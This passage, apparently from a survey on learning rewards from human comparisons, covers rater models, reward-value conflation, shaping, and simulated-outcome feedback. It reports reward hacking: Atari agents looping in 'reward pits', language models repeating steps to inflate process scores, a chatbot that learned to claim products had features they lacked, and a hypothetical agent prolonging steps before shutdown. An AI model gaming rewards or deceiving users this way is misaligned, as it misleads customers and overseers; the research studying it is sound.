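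The hypothesis replaces an unexplained assumption with another one about raters. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and the model can either guess what they mean or ask a question. A rater who thinks ahead may prefer the question because it will lead to a better answer, but a rater who judges only the text on the screen may prefer the guess, and the model will then learn to guess. The developer runs the same code either way, so we can't infer from its success which kind of rater supplied the data. The direct evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game, not from conversations.

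This interpretation also doesn't justify adding up the scores over a conversation. Comparisons of replies to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so the learned scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect which reply scores highest, but they do affect the total. If most replies happen to have positive scores, a model trained to maximize the total could increase it by prolonging the conversation.

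The two readings lead to different methods when raters compare longer stretches of dialogue. With a discount factor of zero, the partial-return model counts only the first reply in each stretch, which Knox calls nonsensical. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the replies. Under the regret model, a developer who wants the language model to learn from the long-term results of its replies needs a true reward function, and getting one requires the difficult estimation of optimal values described earlier.

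### When a value replaces the reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a more dangerous confusion, mistaking a means for an end. In their introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an assistant assumes she enjoys them, it will serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

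They show how badly this can go in a three-state environment. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 and is useful only as a route to the goal. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a reward of $M$ and always leads back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

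Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns $-1 + 20 = 19$, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best policy. The worst is to stay in the instrumental state, which earns −1 at every step.

The instrumental state is nevertheless valuable, because an agent already there has avoided a 100-step wait. Each step avoided is worth 0.186, so the instrumental state's value is 18.63 higher than the common state's. The goal's value is 19.81 higher than the common state's. If the learner uses these values as rewards, the agent can get 18.63 at every step by staying in the instrumental state, whereas a full round averages only 0.38 per step. The agent therefore stays there, which is the worst policy of all.

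A small share of value in the reward is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa V^*,$$

where $\kappa$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. If $\kappa = 0.1$, the instrumental state has a learned reward of $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 18.63 = 0.96$, and the goal has 19.98. Staying earns 0.96 per step, while a full round earns an average of 0.21. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck whenever $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.061. If the goal is worth 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 0.011.

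Their first theorem generalises this calculation. If the degree of conflation stays above some fixed level, however low, then a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$ make every policy that maximises the learned reward earn the worst possible average, −1. The proof shows that $\varepsilon < \kappa/3$ and $M > 9/\kappa^2$ are sufficient, but these conditions are much stricter than necessary. For $M = 20$, they guarantee failure only if $\kappa$ is above 0.67, about eleven times the actual threshold.

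### How ordinary reward learning produces the confusion

The second theorem shows that a standard learner can reach $\kappa = 1$. Suppose raters judge by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The raters compare pairs of single steps that start in the same state, and these pairs link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the raters' value function plus a constant.

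Both steps begin in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out. The raters' choice depends only on how much they value the two states where the steps end. The learner has no term for expectations, so it attributes the whole difference to the rewards of those two states.

The three-state environment meets the conditions. Raters can compare waiting in the common state with reaching the instrumental one, and staying in the instrumental state with reaching the goal. If they know the optimal values, the third theorem says that the resulting agent earns −1 per step whenever

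$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1/100$, this means any goal worth more than about 1.01. The raters in this example know what they want and how to get it. With longer segments, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, because each segment contains more rewards but still only one final value. The first theorem suggests that lengthening the segments may not be enough to prevent the failure.

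Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They illustrate these problems with an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. Someone comparing transcripts will rightly prefer those in which the patient manages the first minute. But a cured patient leaves, so a program that treats the first minute as an end in itself could earn more reward by repeating it and never moving on. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps towards being shut down might keep running to repeat those steps.

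These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Why the two results differ

The advantage also contains the value function, yet it causes no such failure. In an undiscounted task where every action has one certain result,

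$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The advantage is the true reward plus the value of the state the agent enters, minus the value of the state it leaves. When advantages are summed over a trajectory, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. If the agent returns to where it started, the first and last values cancel too, and only the true rewards remain.

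This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. They showed that a designer can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, without changing the optimal policies. Choosing $\Phi = V^*$ gives the optimal advantage. *TACO* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to use tools, gives a short proof for tasks that end. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and the agent can't change that amount.

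In the three-state environment, which never ends, the advantage also subtracts the best average reward from each step's reward. The table sets the value of the common state to zero.

| State and action | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, wait | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Common state, try to move on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state, stay | −1 | 18.63 | −1.19 |
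| Instrumental state, move on | −1 | 18.63 | 0 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the advantage moves on, because it loses 1.19 for each step it stays. An agent rewarded with the value collects the full 18.63 again at every step.

Shaping with a bad value estimate still preserves the optimal policy, because $\Phi$ can be any function. Errors in an approximate advantage can change the optimal policy, because they need not be a difference in $\Phi$ between two states. For example, if 1.5 is added to every step in the grid, the errors add up around a loop instead of cancelling.

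Whether a learner ends up with an advantage or a value depends partly on how the raters judge segments. Regret subtracts the value of the starting state, unlike bootstrapped return. People's answers in the delivery study fell between the two. For a segment that returns to its starting state, the weights fitted to those answers leave about 0.41 of that state's value in the score. A learner that assumes partial return could treat this leftover value as reward, although this did no visible harm in that game.

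If all comparisons start in the same state, the starting value cancels and the answers can't distinguish the two kinds of rater. A learner whose reward depends only on the state can't represent an advantage, which differs between actions in the same state, so it learns a value. If the reward also depends on the action, the learner can fit the answers with $A^*$, but also with $Q^*$, which fails in the three-state environment as the value does. Comparisons between different starting states would help to distinguish $A^*$ from $Q^*$.

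### Signs of anticipated reward in trained systems

The first evidence that learned rewards contain anticipated reward came from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which agents learned eight simulated robot tasks from comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. With 1,400 comparisons from artificial raters, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that this was because the learned reward function gave positive rewards to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

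Those raters chose the clip with more reward without looking ahead, so the anticipated reward must have come from the learner. This is probably because their answers concern whole clips and don't show which moment earned the reward, so the moments leading up to it get some of the credit. Modelling raters correctly may therefore not be enough to keep value out of the reward.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports harm from the same tendency. In several of the nine games, the learned reward tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so it was roughly right overall but imprecise about timing. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose while the true score collapsed.

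Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder the player must use on the way to a key. The agent can reach the rung repeatedly but can complete the level only once, so the game has both of the properties they warn about. In Private Eye, the agent paced below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch them.

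Ibarz and colleagues told human raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the raters also counted reward they anticipated, favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. This comparison had only one run per game with human raters, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. The agent exploited the reward persistently only when the reward model was frozen. While raters kept giving feedback, they could mark down a new exploit once the agent began to use it often.

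Language models show a similar pattern when they learn from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained such a model on human judgements of whether each step was correct. Language models trained on the sum of its scores learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. Replacing the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps avoided this, because adding good steps could no longer raise the total reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports rising rewards, repetitive text and falling accuracy with two kinds of step score.

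A correctness score isn't a value function, so these results don't directly confirm the theorems. They do show the same weakness, which is that a model can earn reward repeatedly for signs of progress towards an answer. Earlier, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models could inflate their total reward by repeating needless steps, and used the difference between neighbouring scores instead. The intermediate scores then cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last scores, regardless of the number of steps.

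Robot researchers have adopted shaping for the same reason. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this estimate were the reward, a robot that paused at 0.9 for 50 steps would collect 45, far more than it could get by finishing at once. They therefore use the estimate in a form of shaping that doesn't change which policy is best. After seeing one demonstration of a new task, their system went from almost never succeeding to succeeding 95% of the time in about 150 attempts. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shaping.

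Only when the added reward has exactly the form the shaping theorem requires does the theorem guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best, and that a bonus given at every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing. *TACO* rewards changes in an estimated value but then rescales the results across groups of attempts, so it uses the shaping theorem to argue for its design and doesn't claim that the optimal policy stays the same.

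## Can feedback be collected so that less has to be estimated?

The methods so far take raters' answers as given and try to infer the missing values or beliefs. A designer can instead change what raters see, or the questions they answer, so that their answers depend on fewer unknowns.

### Steering raters towards a feedback model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting raters to follow a chosen model in the delivery game. They showed some raters each clip's partial return or regret. They taught others to work out the quantity, using practice comparisons with corrections. For the rest, they changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage raters to judge by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

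The table gives the share of answers that the chosen model predicts correctly, first for the control groups described earlier and then for the steered groups.

| Intervention | People per group | Steered towards partial return | Steered towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
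| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing raters the number had a large effect, although nobody told them to use it. But calculating it requires the true reward function, so this method can't be used where the reward is unknown. A designer could substitute the learner's current estimate of the reward, but raters who followed the display would then confirm that estimate even if it was wrong.

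Training also relies on a known reward, because the trainer has to mark the practice answers. A real project could train raters on an invented game and hope that the habit carries over to the real task. When people were tested on a new game, the spaceship task, the habit carried over for partial return but not for regret. People trained on regret rated their ability to work it out at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 among those trained on partial return, and found it harder to concentrate. The control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

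Changing the question requires no knowledge of the reward, but the effects are hard to predict. New wording moved answers modestly towards partial return and had no clear effect for regret. In the version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage raters to judge by change in expected return, but the answers moved significantly towards regret.

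These results are less certain than the number of answers suggests. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, but most groups had only nine or ten people, who each gave about 50 answers. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 1 of the 11 people trained on regret but 9 of the 19 in each of the other groups, so the remaining groups most likely differed in more than their training.

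If raters follow partial return, the learner doesn't need optimal values or a model of what raters expect to happen next. But the constant-shift problem remains. Raters trained on partial return followed it more closely, yet the learned rewards often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the clips, made from random moves, included too few of the early endings needed to determine the constant. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, the policies improved. Steering raters towards regret makes the learner's model of them more accurate, but the learner still has to estimate the optimal values.

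Steering could also stop people from saying what they want. After the first training experiment, people taught to judge by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those taught to judge by regret rated their agreement with theirs at 6.3. This need not harm the learner, because someone can report the rewards in a clip accurately while thinking that other things matter more. But the participants had learned the rewards as sums of money. Someone judging a conversation has no such figures and may not know which of its effects count as "immediate".

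The experiments can't show whether steering changes people's goals, because the researchers supplied the goals. *Position*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, cites decades of behavioural research showing that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in their surroundings, and understand the same question differently. If so, a new question may change the preference it is meant to measure, but so may the original question, "Which path do you prefer?"

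### Comparing complete attempts

A designer can also show raters complete attempts that begin in the same state. If nothing happens by chance, partial return and regret then make the same predictions, as noted earlier. The learner can therefore add up rewards without knowing which score the raters use.

Complete attempts also show raters what the agent did next, so they don't have to guess. This may matter in another way if preferences depend on what raters believe the agent can do, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

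The two scores can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the passage works 40% of the time, and raters who know this see an attempt in which it works and the agent opens the good door. The total reward is 2, so raters who judge by total reward prefer this attempt to stopping. But going on was worth only 0.8 on average, so raters who judge by regret prefer stopping, by 0.2. A learner that assumed these raters were comparing totals would infer that the door is worth 0.8.

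Comparing complete attempts also makes Bayesian reward learning much faster, because the learner no longer has to plan for every guess. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, use preferences between whole demonstrations in place of demonstrated actions. Their method, B-REX, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, so the total for a demonstration $\tau$ is

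$$\sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

The learner calculates $\Phi_\tau$ once for each demonstration. To test new weights, it multiplies them by these stored sums and puts the totals into the Boltzmann formula. On Atari games, B-REX tested 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. With the standard Bayesian method, testing a single reward function would have taken more than ten hours, because a program would first have to learn to play the game under it.

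The learner still has to plan once it has chosen a reward function. B-REX's speed also depends on fixing the features in advance. A neural network learns them from the same preferences, and B-REX then varies only the weights in the network's last layer, so its distribution over reward functions leaves out uncertainty about the features.

Each answer covers a long stretch of behaviour without showing which moments mattered, and this is the main drawback. Knox and colleagues expect longer segments to make it harder to tell which moments mattered, although longer segments also show raters more varied combinations of events. Brown, Goo and colleagues faced this problem with T-REX, the method B-REX builds on, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They had only 12 ranked recordings of most games, which make 66 pairs. To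 get more training data, they cut the recordings into snippets of 50 to 100 frames and gave each snippet the rank of the recording it came from.

Many of these labels are wrong, because a good game can contain bad moments. The snippets also start in different states and stop before the end, so comparing them by total score can give a different result from comparing them by regret. T-REX worked better when the snippet from the better game began at the same point as the one from the worse game, or later. Brown and colleagues think this is partly because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. But a reward for progress resembles a value, so it carries the risks described earlier.

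T-REX nevertheless did better than its best demonstration in seven of eight games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, and in Enduro the snippets didn't work at all, so the researchers used full recordings with fewer frames. These demonstrations came with correct rankings. When online workers ranked them instead, 63% to 88% of the pairs were in the right order, even after the researchers combined six answers for each pair. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

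More comparisons can't always show which step earned the reward. At the fork, moving 2 points from each door to the step before it leaves the total of every complete attempt unchanged, so comparing complete attempts can't reveal the change. As with rewards reconstructed from a policy, crediting the wrong step does no harm until the environment changes.

Raters can express their own views more freely here because nobody has to tell them to ignore the future. But they can't watch every attempt from beginning to end if an agent works for days. If they read a summary instead, learning the reward again requires knowing what they think happened.

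### Showing raters the consequences

The effects of advice often appear only after the conversation has ended. Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight away has to predict whether they will like what they bought, and the assistant can improve its rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* simulates what happens next and shows the rater the result before they give a rating. The simulator supplies the forecast, so the learner doesn't need a belief model for how the rater would have predicted the outcome.

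In the main test, a chatbot had information on the features of three products, and a customer needed the cheapest product with a particular feature. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the service at two shops.

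When this simulated customer judged the service before learning the outcome, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases scored −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customer learned whether the purchase was suitable before judging the service, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18.

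The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
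| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings are a poor guide. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with prepared replies, and none of the training feedback came from people. In a separate check, the language model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

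If the simulator is wrong, the feedback reflects its errors instead of the rater's. Suppose the passage at the fork works 40% of the time, but 60% of the time in the simulator. Going on is worth 0.8 but looks worth 1.2 on average, so it appears better than stopping. A learner could avoid this error by fitting a reward function to the outcomes raters saw. It would learn that the door is worth 2, and could then plan with better information about the passage. *RLHS* instead attaches each judgement to the chatbot's replies, so errors in the simulation affect which replies the chatbot learns to give.

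But if the simulator works out the outcome without reading the conversation, the chatbot can't exploit these errors by making false claims. This may be why a weak simulator still helped. Purchases scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated outcomes, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it covers $N$ steps, the difference in reward that remains hidden from the rater is at most

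$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. It holds if the simulated steps are accurate.

Showing raters a single outcome can distort comparisons even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose one piece of advice leads to 10 points 10% of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 0.5. The first is worth twice as much on average. But a rater who follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and sees one outcome of each prefers the second 56% of the time, because the first usually leads to 0. A learner that treats these answers as comparisons of the advice itself will rank the second higher. Showing raters several outcomes at once would reduce this problem.

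Raters may also not know what they missed. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the \$950 model, and the customer bought it. A rater who learns only that the purchase is suitable has no reason to complain. The researchers also tested a version that reveals all the products, which is practical when there are only three. In a larger task, showing raters the best alternative would require finding it first, so the learner would again have to estimate an optimal value.
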